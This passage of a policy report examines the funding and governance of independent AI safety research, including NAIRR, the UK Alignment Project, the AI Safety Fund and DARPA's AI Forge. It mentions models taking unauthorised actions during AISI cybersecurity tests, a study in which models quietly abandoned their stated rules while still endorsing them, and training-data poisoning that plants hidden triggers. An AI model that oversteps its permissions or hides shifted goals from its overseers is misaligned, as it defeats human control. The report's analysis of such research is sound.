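The count of eight or nine programmes without a clear path is the weakest of Lavinda's main results. In the first pass, most of the eight had the label "unclear", and only one, Anthropic's team plan for scientists, had a definite "yes" for a further hurdle. The second pass rated that plan only "possible". The passes also produced very different counts of eligibility conditions, 54 and 37, because some application forms can count as one condition or several. Lavinda reports both sets of answers without reconciling them. Both passes used a model to read the same pages, so agreement between them does not rule out a shared mistake.

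Even where the two passes agreed perfectly, Lavinda's results depend on which page she saved. Her source for NAIRR was a general page on NSF's website, and the pilot was coded as stating no duration in both passes. But the 2024 call gives a duration of 12 months, as does Dahan's presentation, which also includes a requirement that researchers report on their progress. For OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, Lavinda found a term of 365 days, which OpenAI may have added after Adan and colleagues found none nine months earlier. Her figures show what a researcher would learn from one official page, and some of the missing terms may exist elsewhere.

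Lavinda also followed one award at an unnamed US university. She had received a workspace with 25 seats and wanted supervised students to use it. Under the university's policy, staff had to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She sent a request that limited the work to public or unrestricted scientific information, and asked whether this was allowed and who could approve it. The system created a ticket, but after 18 days she had not received an answer, a request for documents or the name of anyone responsible.

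This is a single case, reported by the person who was waiting. She gave the date of the request herself, and her saved screenshots do not show it. Eighteen days is not unusually long for a university, although she notes that she still had no reply by the time of publication. The case shows how an award can stall without anyone refusing it. The company can count 25 seats as delivered while no student has permission to log in. A safety team might well wait longer, since it would have to explain why it wants a chatbot to produce dangerous text.

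Lavinda proposes that programmes report five things:

- the share of awards that reach a first substantive use
- the time from award to first use
- whether the university has approved the work, has yet to decide or does not need to
- whether the work is still going on after a fixed period, such as 90 days
- who is responsible for added team members, restricted data and administration

If a programme made 100 awards and 60 teams began work, its first-use rate would be 60%. A low rate could have several causes, and the information on approval would help to distinguish delays at a university from a researcher's loss of interest. She also asks universities to publish who decides on such requests, what evidence they need and how long they take.

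NAIRR's operations centre could adopt all of these measures, which would make the figure of over 800 projects much more informative. The measures would not show whether the research was independent, though, because a company that admitted only harmless projects could still report that every award led to use within a week.

### Who controls the test

Adan and colleagues offer a framework for judging independence directly, based on power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority, which belongs to whoever decides what to test and how to score the answers, and infrastructure authority, which belongs to whoever controls the computers, data, funding and model access. Access covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and suits the setting it is meant to inform. Independence is whether the evaluators can publish,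 repeat and continue the test without a provider's permission.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 projects on AI evaluation in Africa between 2022 and 2025. In one of them, Uhura, the African research community Masakhane translated a science quiz and a test of truthfulness into six African languages and used them to test OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team designed the test and published it independently, but it could see only the models' replies, and the companies could have ended its access. Adan and colleagues rate the project's independence as partial.

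Only two projects received a high rating. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of GPU time, which a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for, to study how much data speech recognition needs in two African languages. A group of South African universities studied sentiment in more than 115,000 tweets, using its own hardware and some paid cloud services. None of the 12 projects achieved more than partial independence through control over the design alone.

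These cases suggest that modest funding from an outside source can give researchers a lot of freedom. However, both of the highly rated teams worked with models they could run themselves. If Sunbird had used its grant to test GPT-4o, OpenAI would still have decided which version it saw and for how long. Adan and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. And they don't seem to apply their categories consistently. Under their rules, credits from a provider count as partial control over infrastructure, but they classify Uhura and two other projects that relied on such credits as having no control.

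A shortage of money does not fully explain who controls joint safety tests. Adan and colleagues also examined three such tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the third, on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore's institute ran them and supplied the scoring method. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, and in most risk categories the disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team was well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scorer. Canada is a rich country, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three tests either. The published reports do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to.

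A NAIRR team that runs an open model on a federal supercomputer controls nearly every part of its test for the 12 months of its allocation. A team with OpenAI credits can write its own questions and must make its results public, but OpenAI controls the model and can change it during the test. Adan and colleagues recommend that developers offer access for several years at a time, with a right to renew and access to a model's internals where the research requires it. None of the company programmes they reviewed renews automatically.

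## The Alignment Project in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that studies and tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds alignment research, which looks for ways to build AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. Unlike the NAIRR pilot, it can pay researchers' salaries as well as supply computing time. It combines public money with contributions from companies, philanthropists and investors, and its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

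The fund started with over £15 million. In February 2026 OpenAI added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and this and other new contributions brought the total above £27 million. AISI chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, so academics can receive company money without applying to the company. But the projects AISI has described do not appear to need access to a company's model. The fund's rules also give donors more room to influence the awards than NSF gave Amazon.

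### What the contributors gave

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, nine partners joined AISI at the start. Six more joined in February 2026. The announcements give figures for only two of the fifteen, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services.

| Contributor | Stated contribution |
|---|---|
| AISI | Public money from its parent department, expert staff and the running of the fund |
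| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | Computing resources, amount not stated |
| Microsoft | Amount not disclosed |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Help with administering OpenAI's grant |
| UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (both UK public funders) | Amounts not stated |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Australia's AI Safety Institute | Amounts not stated |
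| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures | Amounts not stated |

The entry for Anthropic comes from Transformer's news report *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, while the government mentions computing credits only from Amazon. Microsoft did not disclose the size of its pledge, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition*.

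OpenAI contributed about 21% of the £27 million total. The announcements do not make clear whether that total also includes all of Amazon's credits. If it does, the two companies gave £10.6 million, or 39%. Without figures for Anthropic and Microsoft, outsiders cannot tell whether most of the money came from companies that sell AI.

### From call to contract

AISI opened the call on 30 July 2025 and closed it on 10 September. Researchers in any country could apply through a university, nonprofit or company. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with that organisation, so most doctoral students could only be collaborators. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and 200 on the budget.

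The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for these submissions: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness of the results, and the team's ability to deliver them. Research sponsors, the experts AISI assigns to proposals, reviewed the submissions first. AISI then shortlisted 101 teams. Each team had about four weeks to work with a sponsor on a full proposal with a detailed budget.

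A panel without the sponsors assessed the full proposals, so that sponsors could not champion teams they had helped. A selection board then made the funding decisions. But AISI also allowed each funder in the coalition to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". This is a large difference from NSF's programme, in which Amazon could not see any proposals.

The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In the first stage, for which AISI had scheduled about a week, its sponsors judged short summaries and eliminated about 700 proposals. The independent panel saw full proposals, but only from the 101 shortlisted teams, 60 of which received grants.

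A successful team's institution signs a funding agreement with one or more of the funders. AISI does not negotiate its standard agreement, and the other funders may set different terms, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The funders usually pay monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, so the institution must cover the costs first. If a team cannot finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back.

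Grantees can also receive cloud computing, and an AISI expert typically holds a monthly call with them. Start-ups have a separate route, in which private investors fund them in exchange for a share of the company.

AISI had planned to tell applicants the outcome by 19 November 2025. The UK government announced the awards in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The 60 projects were spread across eight countries, and the government promised a second round that summer. AISI has since closed applications and considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants, according to its *The Alignment Project*.

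### Conflicts of interest, ownership and publication

The fullest public account of the terms is the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a list of answers to applicants. In its one sentence on conflicts of interest, AISI promises to consider them from the first review onwards. The document does not define a conflict or explain what happens when someone has one, so it is unclear, for instance, whether a reviewer who consults for Anthropic would have to withdraw from discussing an application.

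The rules on intellectual property are more specific. Grantees own what they create, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can extend to others. Amazon received a similar licence under the fairness programme. However, the Alignment Project is a coalition, and AISI does not explain whether the licence belongs to AISI alone or to every backer. Even if only AISI holds the licence, it could extend it to OpenAI or Anthropic. That could be useful, since a safety method has little effect until developers adopt it.

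Grantees' freedom to publish is less certain. At a webinar in August 2025, an applicant asked whether papers would need approval, given the number of funders involved. AISI replied that it would settle any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the source of its money. It expected ordinary reporting rules for most grants and extra concerns about commercial secrets where investors were involved. Grantees should clarify a funder's requirements before releasing results.

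These answers predate the first awards and do not show that any funder can block a paper, but they offer less protection than the fairness programme's requirement to publish promptly. The difference matters most for company-funded projects, because AISI's standard agreement may not apply to them. For example, Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant, and it is unclear from the announcements whose agreement those teams sign.

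### Did OpenAI influence the selection?

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's funding does not create a selection process or influence the existing one, and only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the Alignment Project can support.

The timetable supports this. Applicants submitted their full proposals by October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its grant. They had no public sign that OpenAI would become a donor, so they had little reason to write proposals that would please it. AISI had also published the fund's criteria before OpenAI joined.

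The timetable does not show how AISI chose the additional projects. If the fund spends £27 million on 60 projects, the average grant is £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would pay for about 33 projects and OpenAI's £5.6 million for about 12 more. OpenAI had no influence on which teams benefited if AISI ranked the 101 full proposals and went further down its list, but it had substantial influence if it picked 12 of the 68 proposals that the original money could not cover.

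In its statement, OpenAI describes the first procedure, but the rule that lets each funder score applications would permit the second. OpenAI does not mention that rule or say whether it scored any applications. AISI could show which procedure was used by publishing which funder paid for each project and whether any project moved ahead of one with a higher score.

OpenAI speaks only for itself, and the argument from timing does not apply to the other companies. Anthropic and Amazon were already backers when the call opened. Applicants knew that both were contributing, and both could have used the scoring rule from the start.

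A donor could also influence the research agenda. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks for work on how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. AISI says it describes some topics in more detail mainly because it or its collaborators have worked on them. It also refers applicants to lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Those lists are optional, and AISI accepts good ideas that are not on its own list.

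The agenda favours research that developers can use. AISI wants projects to develop "mitigations", meaning ways to reduce a risk, and asks applicants to consider the needs of industry or regulators. A new method for training models would fit well, but a study of how many teenagers depend on a chatbot would not, although it could embarrass a company more. Studying dangerous behaviour by AI systems is part of AISI's job, so the narrow scope is weak evidence of company influence, but it limits what the public can learn from the fund.

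The seven expert advisers are another possible channel. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says they guide the fund's direction and research focus, while the UK government describes the project as "led by" them. One is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformer identified him as a member of OpenAI's board, but the government's list of advisers gives only his university post. Kolter had also worked with AISI on methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, according to *Academic Engagement*, which the institute published under its earlier name, the UK AI Safety Institute.

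Sydney Levine, another adviser, works at Google DeepMind, which competes with the donors but does not appear among them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the 60 grants.

All these people have relevant expertise, and a fund without advisers from the field would probably choose worse projects. The rules neither give the advisers a vote on applications nor exclude them from the review. AISI should at least state whether Bengio had any part in a round his own organisation applied to, and whether Kolter took part in discussions about OpenAI's money. OpenAI's claim is plausible for the first round, but readers have to take the company's word for it.

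### What the projects study

LawZero's project, Scientist AI, aims to build a system that is safe by design. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive. The system also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it.

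The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. A designer can make an AI system, unlike a person, forget what it has learned. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues plan to study whether designers could use this to influence how a system behaves. They also want to model how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions current optimisers will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli's method follows a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this lets them steer training towards safer models. Another Stanford professor, Benjamin Van Roy, plans to describe mathematically how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system,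 according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

An early result comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which lists the Alignment Project in its acknowledgements. Developers cannot show a model the right behaviour for every situation it will meet, so in alignment midtraining they train it on many documents about the values it should have before teaching it to act as an assistant. They hope it will then apply those values in unfamiliar situations.

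Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where the model decides which ship to send on a trading run. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave each model 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the two led to different choices.

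The midtraining worked in the main experiment, where the charter model followed the charter in 90% of the test cases and the profit model chose the most profitable option in 92%. Baines and colleagues then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with decisions that favoured the opposite motive. This time, the charter model followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the profit model chose the most profitable option in 46%.

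In ordinary conversation, the charter model given the conflicting examples could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. A developer that only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

In another test, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's rules and left out two. Midtraining on the charter raised one model's rate of following the two missing rules from 19% to 53%, and another model's from 26% to 37%. The models therefore learned something from the documents, but far too little for a developer to rely on.

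### Whether grantees can examine company models

Baines and colleagues ran their experiments on Google's Gemma 3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which have public weights. They needed base models that they could retrain repeatedly, which credits for a commercial chatbot would not have allowed. They also had to reconstruct the method from public descriptions. They warn that companies probably do it differently and ask for more openness about research. Their finding is a good reason to doubt the method as outsiders understand it, but only a developer can check whether its own version has the same weakness.

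The fund does not close this gap. AISI offers grantees cash, cloud computing, expert advice and API credits, but does not advertise deep access or early access to unreleased models. Some of the 60 teams may use API credits for black-box tests of commercial chatbots. But Bergemann and Morris need no such access for their theory, and the other projects described here concern new systems, training methods or mathematical models.

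OpenAI presents this as a sensible division of work, arguing that developers are uniquely placed to do research that requires frontier models and a great deal of computing power, while outsiders can explore theory and ideas that do not fit a company's plans. It adds that such ideas may matter most if today's methods stop working as AI advances. This is a reasonable case for funding theory. But the arrangement leaves the study of OpenAI's own models, where independent checks would be most valuable, largely to OpenAI.

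Most of the Alignment Project is therefore better understood as research for AI companies to use than as research on their systems. This helps researchers stay independent. An economist who needs nothing from OpenAI can criticise the company without losing access to a model, and there is a public body between her and the donor. But even if the fund supports such researchers well, the public may learn little from their work about the chatbots on sale.

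### The AI Safety Fund

The older AI Safety Fund took the opposite approach to commercial models. In 2024 it would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. This condition did not guarantee special access to the models. The fund began in October 2023 with over $10 million from the Forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

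The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation that the Forum described as independent, administered the fund for the companies. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over and has managed the fund directly ever since, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

The change weakened the fund's independence even if it affected no grant decisions. Previously, a company that disliked a proposal would have had to persuade an outside administrator to reject it. An association founded by the donor companies now runs the fund. A researcher who hopes for a second grant must consider how that association will react to her first paper.

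The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, says that the Forum began managing the fund because Meridian was winding down. It does not suggest that the companies had wanted more control. The Forum also announced more than $5 million for 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals through what it calls a "rigorous review process". It does not identify the reviewers or describe any new safeguard to replace the outside administrator. The fund had invited the proposals in late 2024, when Meridian still managed it, so some of the selection may have happened before the Forum took over.

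At least four of the 11 grantees are universities. The University of Illinois received money to study the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that operate computers, and the nonprofit SecureBio received money to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm. This work could easily produce findings that reflect badly on a member company, so the list of grantees does not suggest that the companies avoided awkward subjects.

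Future grants are harder to predict. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent obstacles to progress in AI safety. The Forum, an industry body, will therefore decide which obstacles are urgent. It could restore some independence from industry by hiring another outside administrator or publishing the reviewers' names and scores.

### AISI as funder and tester

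A government institute is less likely than a small nonprofit to close without warning, but AISI is not secure either. Ministers created it in 2023 without legislation, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national security, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A later government could change its priorities again or end its grants without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

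Unlike an ordinary funding agency, AISI tests frontier models, some of them before release. It has no legal power to demand early access, so it also depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic give money to the institute's fund, decide whether it can see their unreleased models, and have an interest in what it reports about them. AISI could therefore come under pressure to write gentler reports or to avoid funding research that a developer would resent.

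There is some evidence that AISI has not given way to such pressure. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which models took unauthorised actions during AISI's own cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 is a model from Anthropic, which had backed the Alignment Project from the start. All six investigators worked for AISI, yet they published a report on the model's alignment failures. But AISI had an unusually strong reason to publish, because it also had to explain what had gone wrong in its own tests. The case is weaker evidence of how AISI would treat findings it could withhold without anyone noticing.

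*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that nobody has a duty to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model before release, so the public might never learn of a refusal. If AISI published the number of requests that each company refused, readers could judge whether a critical report had led a company to deny the institute access.

The combination of roles could also help academics. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* tells applicants to AISI's separate Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, that AISI could use their research to test real models. For example, a university team might develop a test for hidden goals on a model with public weights, and AISI could then run it on an unreleased commercial model that the team could not access. But AISI and the developer would decide which version to test and how much of the results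 to publish, and the academics might never see the data they would need to check the results.

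## AI Forge, a forum of US agencies, companies and universities

In June 2026 NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, announced AI Forge. The programme will pay university teams to study how to make advanced AI easier to understand, control and protect from attack. The two agencies developed it with CAISI, which tests commercial models for the government. Frontier AI companies helped choose the research topics and are due to join the forum that runs the programme. They may therefore have more influence over the research than Amazon had over the fairness programme, but it is unclear from AI Forge's public pages whether companies can vote on projects.

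AI Forge began with three fields. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does. AI control research looks for ways to limit the harm from a model that may not be trustworthy. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone attacks it. The White House had asked for a DARPA-led programme on all three in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

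In October 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, put AI Forge's funding at $40 million in a release published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. It did not say how many years the money covers or how the department and NSF would share the cost. The $40 million would pay for at most 26 projects at $1.5 million each, the first cycle's limit per project.

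### Setting the agenda

The agenda comes from a workshop in January 2026. According to *AI Forge*, the DARPA report that sets out the research topics, the workshop brought together eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on a list of problems, which DARPA, NSF and CAISI helped turn into 15 challenges, five in each field. The report also draws on the Action Plan and on conversations with the people who wrote the plan.

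Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, lists the workshop's participants in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026) as the companies, the AI officers, NSF and NIST, with no universities. Neither he nor the report names the eight companies. In June, DARPA published a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), asking universities to describe their strengths and rank the three fields by interest. But the agencies had already published the 15 challenges, and DARPA did not invite universities to suggest others in the request.

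DARPA promised to update the challenges every six months. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, from GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, lists nine challenges for the second cycle. The list adds a fourth field, AI assurance, which concerns how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. One of the nine challenges is about controlling AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves. GovSignals does not say who took part in the revision. By then CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

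### Two of the challenges

One of the original challenges is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without looking inside the model. Suppose an AI agent orders spare parts for an air base and, after three weeks without a mistake, orders the wrong engine. The cause might be an ambiguous message on the second day, a change in the supplier's catalogue or a gradual drift in how the agent interprets its task. DARPA wants tools that monitor such a system, keep a reliable record of what happened and let an investigator test each explanation, for instance by running the agent again without the ambiguous message.

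A method like this could also be useful to independent researchers with no military connection, who usually have only black-box access to commercial models.

Another challenge concerns attacks on training data. An attacker can plant a few altered files in a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular situation, then misbehaves. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that data from the whole internet is clean, so it asks for ways to limit how much suspect data can affect the model, and for tests that detect the effects even if nobody finds the files.

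A team studying this would plant altered files, train models on them and measure how well its defence works. Like Baines and colleagues, it would need computing time and a model it can retrain rather than credits for a finished chatbot.

### From abstract to demonstration

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how a university team gets an award, called a Project Venture. The university first joins the forum, which does not require an existing federal contract. Riverside Research, the administrator, then sends the call for proposals to the forum's members. Each university can submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. If two teams at a university apply, the reviewers assess only the first submission that meets the requirements.

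Riverside passes the abstracts to the Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day. The lead researcher or a co-investigator presents the proposal, preferably in person, and the university normally pays for the trip. The Council makes the final choice, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each successful university. The team then has 12 months to do the work and demonstrate its results to the Council. The "6-month venture cycles" in Marge's slides are probably the intervals between calls, since GovSignals expects a new call about every six months.

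In the first cycle, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. DARPA had earlier suggested a range from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The money can pay for students, postdoctoral researchers, travel and time off from teaching for professors. The principal investigator must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Teams estimate their computing needs separately and must justify the amount, but there is no fixed limit.

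GovSignals mentions a technical review of proposals to the Council and refers applicants to the evaluation criteria in the call, but it does not list the criteria or name the reviewers. The Council may use outside experts, as NSF did for the fairness programme.

The programme moved quickly at first. DARPA published its request for information on 1 June, received nearly 130 responses, and had closed the first cycle by late August. At that point GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Neither DARPA's programme page nor the GovSignals page for the second cycle, both from the autumn, mentions any award. Riverside may have signed subcontracts that the agencies have not announced, but for now outsiders can judge the programme only by its rules and plans.

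### Who can take part

Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. The principal investigator and any co-investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign nationals can join a team, and GovSignals gives the example of a technical lead on an H-1B work visa.

Foreign participants, including permanent residents, must each submit a justification, complete a DARPA form and upload two identity documents. DARPA must approve these participants before they take part in the pitch phase. The website does not give the grounds for refusal or the usual waiting time. These requirements could be a serious obstacle for a laboratory whose doctoral students mostly come from abroad. By contrast, the Alignment Project accepted applications from researchers in any country.

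National laboratories, non-academic federal agencies and the research centres that universities run mainly for the Defense Department cannot participate. A team may include consultants or companies if Riverside approves. The public rules do not exclude the developer of the model under study, so a company could in principle supply the model and also work on the project that tests it.

### Licensing and publication

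Teams should release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, as in the fairness programme. GovSignals encourages the Apache 2.0 licence and allows equivalents with the government's approval. A rival company, a hospital or another university could therefore use a safety tool from the programme without joining the forum.

A tool may also depend on software that the university owned before the project began. Teams must disclose such software, including any not under a permissive licence, but the public rules do not require them to release it under an open one. If the new code works only with the older software, its open licence is of little use to anyone who cannot get that software.

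The rules on publication are less clear. All work must meet the programme's requirements for "Fundamental Research", which in US government policy means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. This suggests that teams should be able to publish their results, but the website does not give them an explicit right to publish, set a deadline for publishing or rule out the agencies, Riverside or a company reviewing manuscripts.

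These terms may appear in the subcontracts. In its request for information, DARPA asked universities which government clauses usually slow their negotiations, and gave publication restrictions as an example. DARPA therefore knew that such restrictions could delay an agreement, but its question does not show that AI Forge will impose them. Before relying on the word "fundamental", a university should therefore read the clauses that Riverside must pass on from its government contract.

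An open-source licence does not solve this problem, because it covers only the code and other material a team releases. Suppose a team builds a test and finds that one company's model fails it in 30% of cases. Even if the team released the test under Apache 2.0, a confidentiality clause could stop it from naming the model. Other researchers could run the test, but only on models they could access.

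### Whether companies can vote on projects

The Governing Council selects the projects, but the programme's public pages do not list the council's members. A diagram in Marge's slides shows DARPA as lead and NSF as co-lead, a Scientific Advisory Board made up of the frontier AI companies, and a separate National Security Advisory Board. The word "advisory" suggests that the companies do not vote, but neither the slides nor the website includes a voting rule.

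Other descriptions allow for a larger company role. NSF writes that the forum will consist of industry, university and government participants and will "identify, fund and manage" the research. If the forum as a whole has these tasks, companies could take part in all three. There is also no public rule on conflicts of interest, such as a requirement that a company's representative leave the room when the Council discusses a study of that company's model.

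Even without a vote, a company could influence which projects go ahead. Suppose a team proposes to give an AI agent a month of office work and trace the causes of its mistakes. If the developer tells the Council that it cannot supply enough credits, or that the experiment would not work on its model, officials who do not know the system in detail may find it hard to disagree. They might then choose a different project, and outsiders could not tell why, as with NAIRR's matching committee.

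Companies may also learn a lot about the universities. DARPA told respondents that it would share their answers, which describe each university's researchers, facilities and interests, with the forum's advisers but not with the public. Those advisers would include representatives of frontier AI companies once they joined. It is unclear whether the advisers also see the later abstracts, which contain research ideas.

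GovSignals' list of participants names 13 government sponsors. Eleven are military or intelligence bodies, such as the Army, US Cyber Command and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The other two are NSF and CAISI. The list names the universities that have joined but no companies, so readers can't tell which companies advise the forum, even though companies are more likely than universities to have commercial interests that conflict with the research.

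### What the companies give and what they get

DARPA promises university researchers access to computing power and models on the scale that frontier companies use. In the first cycle, teams get this access through the cloud rather than running the models on their own machines. They request computing time or model credits, both of which appear in Marge's diagram of the forum. The public pages do not specify how much each company will contribute, or whether the credits are donated or purchased.

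Credits for closed models normally provide black-box access. That would be enough for the project on long-running failures, which is supposed to work without a model's internals. But another of the original challenges is to find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions. A team needs the weights for that, so it would have to study an open model unless a company made a special agreement. On its website, AI Forge does not promise weights, training data, unreleased versions or models without filters, and it does not mention a safe harbour for teams that need to send a model dangerous requests.

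DARPA tells companies that, in return, AI Forge can give them credibility in national security work and access to leading university talent. Marge's diagram also includes intellectual property, early software releases and a pool of talent. These are probably benefits for the companies too, because they closely resemble the incentives in an earlier proposal for a similar programme.

That proposal came from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, a month before the Action Plan appeared. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) recommended that DARPA and NSF jointly lead a consortium of government, AI companies and universities. Companies would provide model access and computing credits. In exchange, publicly funded researchers would work on their problems, and the companies would get shared rights in the results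 and early access to new safety methods.

AI Forge has the same two lead agencies and three kinds of participant as the memo's proposal, but this does not prove that the memo inspired it. The idea also appears in the Action Plan, and the memo drew on a national commission's recommendations and existing bills in Congress.

The topics differ somewhat. Kraprayoon wanted research on how models develop unexpected abilities, the security of AI hardware, and the behaviour of many agents acting together. AI Forge's first list includes a challenge on groups of agents but none devoted to hardware. Kraprayoon also proposed a fellowship for doctoral students and early-career researchers, some of whom would have run small, fast grants for fixed terms. The memo put the cost at around $40 million a year, including the grants. AI Forge can pay students through its projects but does not offer them a fellowship.

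AI Forge improves on Kraprayoon's memo mainly in its licensing rules. Under the memo's plan, companies in the consortium would have kept full commercial rights and the government would have had unlimited rights for its own purposes. A small firm or a foreign university might have needed separate permission to use a result. Under AI Forge's open-source rule, everyone has that permission, at least for new work.

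Kraprayoon also explained that companies might cooperate because they need secure products to win customers in regulated industries, and joint research would let them share the cost of developing those products. This is a good reason for a company to help develop a defence against data poisoning, which it could use itself, but a weaker reason to give credits to a team that plans to publish a list of the company's failures.

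### The case for moving fast

In DARPA's June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), Marge argued that neither universities nor companies could easily do this research alone. Companies have the models and computing power, while universities have the researchers and can work on basic questions. DARPA adds that companies underfund many national security problems because solving them offers no immediate profit.

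The argument is strongest for research that needs a lot of computing. A team that wants to test a defence against data poisoning may have to train many versions of a model, varying the amount of altered data and the kind of attack. An ordinary university grant might not cover this. Unlike NAIRR, AI Forge also pays for people.

Frequent calls also let the agencies add a new kind of attack to the next list of challenges instead of waiting years for a new programme. Short applications limit how much the Council has to read. One five-page abstract from each of 129 institutions would come to at most 645 pages, apart from forms and CVs.

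But the universities may not be able to keep up. DARPA asked them whether they had ever completed a subcontract with federal clauses within 30 days of selection. Lavinda's wait for permission to use a few chatbot accounts suggests that some could find this difficult. A fast timetable favours universities with large contract offices and experience of defence work, even if a less experienced university has the better idea.

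Twelve months is also a short time for research. A team might spend the first two or three months hiring a postdoctoral researcher and arranging access to the models. The fairness programme, by comparison, funded projects for up to three years. A year can be enough to build a test or try a defence, but it is less suited to studying how a system that keeps learning changes over a long period.

The final demonstration may reinforce this preference for quick results. A working monitor is easier to show to the Council than a year's findings on why a promising method fails, though those findings could save other researchers a lot of time. GovSignals invites unsuccessful applicants to submit revised ideas in later cycles, but does not say how a successful project could continue after its first year.

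### The limit of one entry

DARPA allowed each university only one response to its request for information, citing "administrative clarity". The limit on abstracts similarly keeps the number of proposals manageable. It also lets a small institution such as Dakota State University submit as many as MIT or Carnegie Mellon.

The limit disadvantages universities with several good teams. If eight groups at one university want to apply, seven must drop out before the Council sees their ideas. The administration has to choose among them, because each abstract needs its endorsement. It might favor a famous professor over a junior one, or a project that builds a useful tool over one that could embarrass a company the university hopes to work with.

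The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* asked staff to tell the research office about their expertise and past work, so that the office would write a single response on behalf of the whole university.

A researcher can be a co-investigator on any number of abstracts from other universities, and these do not count towards her own university's limit. One of the seven rejected groups could therefore join a team elsewhere, but it would need to find a partner that was applying on a similar subject and had not already used its only entry.

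### An agenda for defence

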